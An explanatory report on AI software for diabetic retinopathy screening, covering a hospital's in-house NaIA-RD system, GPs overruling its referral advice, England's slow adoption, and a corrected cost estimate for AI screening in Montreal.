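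The hospital's developers wrote their own software, NaIA-RD, after considering six certified products, including IDx-DR, RetCAD and SELENA+. They concluded that none fully suited the hospital's patients, cameras and way of taking photographs, and that few could exchange data with its records system. They relied on public information and did not contact the manufacturers, who might have been able to solve some of these problems.

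The developers also tested the software against the majority view of three ophthalmologists. Of 122 past screening decisions, 30 involved referable disease. The software would have flagged about 28 of these, while the GPs had referred about 13. The difference was clear even with so few cases.

| | 2018–2019 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GP referrals to the ophthalmologist | Baseline | 13.3% lower |
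| Patients given an eye examination in person | 3.08% | 4.65% |

The GPs referred fewer people, yet the ophthalmologist found that more people needed an examination. The comparison excludes 2020 and 2021, when the share of patients with unreadable photographs rose sharply, possibly because of the pandemic. Without a control group, the comparison cannot show that the software caused the improvement. The baseline years also had unusually few examinations, and the later rate was similar to the rate in the programme's early years. Delayed care during the pandemic could also have left more disease to find.

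The differences between GPs are more revealing, because all four read photographs from the same patient population with the same software.

| GP | Patients read | Followed the software's advice to refer | Referred | Given an eye examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

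At GP 3's rate, about 1,000 more of GP 1's patients would have had an eye examination. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier decisions reviewed 328 cases in which a GP had seen only mild disease and overruled the software's recommendation to refer. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software in 306 (93%). A hospital can therefore lose much of the benefit of accurate software if a doctor habitually overrules it. A service with human readers should compare their decisions in this way at least once a year.

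Pinto and colleagues argue that NaIA-RD could safely replace the GPs' reading, because they found no sight-threatening case that a GP had referred and the software had missed. This comparison leaves out disease that both missed. The GPs saw the software's advice first and almost always accepted its all-clears, so they were a weak check on its mistakes. Replacing the GPs would cut the total number of readings by about three-quarters, but the ophthalmologist would have 1.84 times as many cases to review.

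### Where England stands

According to Retinal Physician, England's national screening programme had not adopted AI for general use by mid-2026, even though English researchers have produced some of the strongest evidence for doing so. An earlier evaluation of 20,258 screening visits found that software could replace the first human grader cost-effectively. In the London comparison of eight systems, the software's sensitivity for proliferative disease was similar to or higher than that of the first human graders.

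The amount of grading work saved would depend heavily on the product. Of the 2.2 million people screened each year, the best system would spare human graders about 1.7 million cases and the worst only 572,000. Work for the UK National Screening Committee found that most commercial systems still lack both comparative accuracy data from diverse populations and prospective studies of their use in a live service.

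England can wait to adopt the software because it already has trained graders and high attendance. An Australian clinic where nobody reads photographs loses more by waiting, but it also lacks the graders who, in England, would catch the software's errors.

### Montreal's CAD 49 per patient

Antaki and colleagues estimate that AI screening would save their Montreal hospital 49 Canadian dollars (CAD) per patient, or CAD 245,635 a year for 5,000 patients. They compare it with usual care, in which an ophthalmologist examines every patient at about CAD 118 each. AI screening costs CAD 30 per patient, and the hospital also pays for examinations of people with inconclusive results or false alarms.

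The published table has no entry for examining people the software correctly flags. They made up 28 of the 115 patients in the trial, equivalent to about 1,217 of 5,000. The researchers may have treated these examinations as follow-up care the patients would need anyway. But the total for usual care already includes one examination for each of these patients, so a fair comparison has to count them in both totals.

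| Cost for 5,000 patients, CAD | Usual care | AI, as published | AI, with the missing examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 590,500 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Examining inconclusive cases | – | 76,765 | 76,765 |
| Examining false alarms | – | 118,100 | 118,100 |
| Examining correctly flagged patients | – | – | About 143,800 |
| Total | 590,500 | 344,865 | About 488,700 |
| Saving per patient | – | 49 | About 20 |

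More specific software could restore the saving. Each patient who avoids the ophthalmologist saves CAD 118, and each patient screened costs CAD 30. In the trial, only 43% of patients would have avoided the examination. If a newer system raised that to 70%, the saving would be about CAD 53 per patient. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of missed disease.

The estimate for England is much lower, at £8 million to £10 million a year, or about £4 per person screened. The software there would replace a grader's reading of a photograph, which costs far less than an ophthalmologist's examination.

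The Montreal calculation also assumes that all 5,000 patients currently have the examination. Screening everyone with AI would cost more than the hospital spends now if, on the corrected figures, fewer than about 83% do. Many remote Aboriginal services are well below that level, so AI screening would probably increase their spending on eye care, mainly because more people would have their eyes checked.
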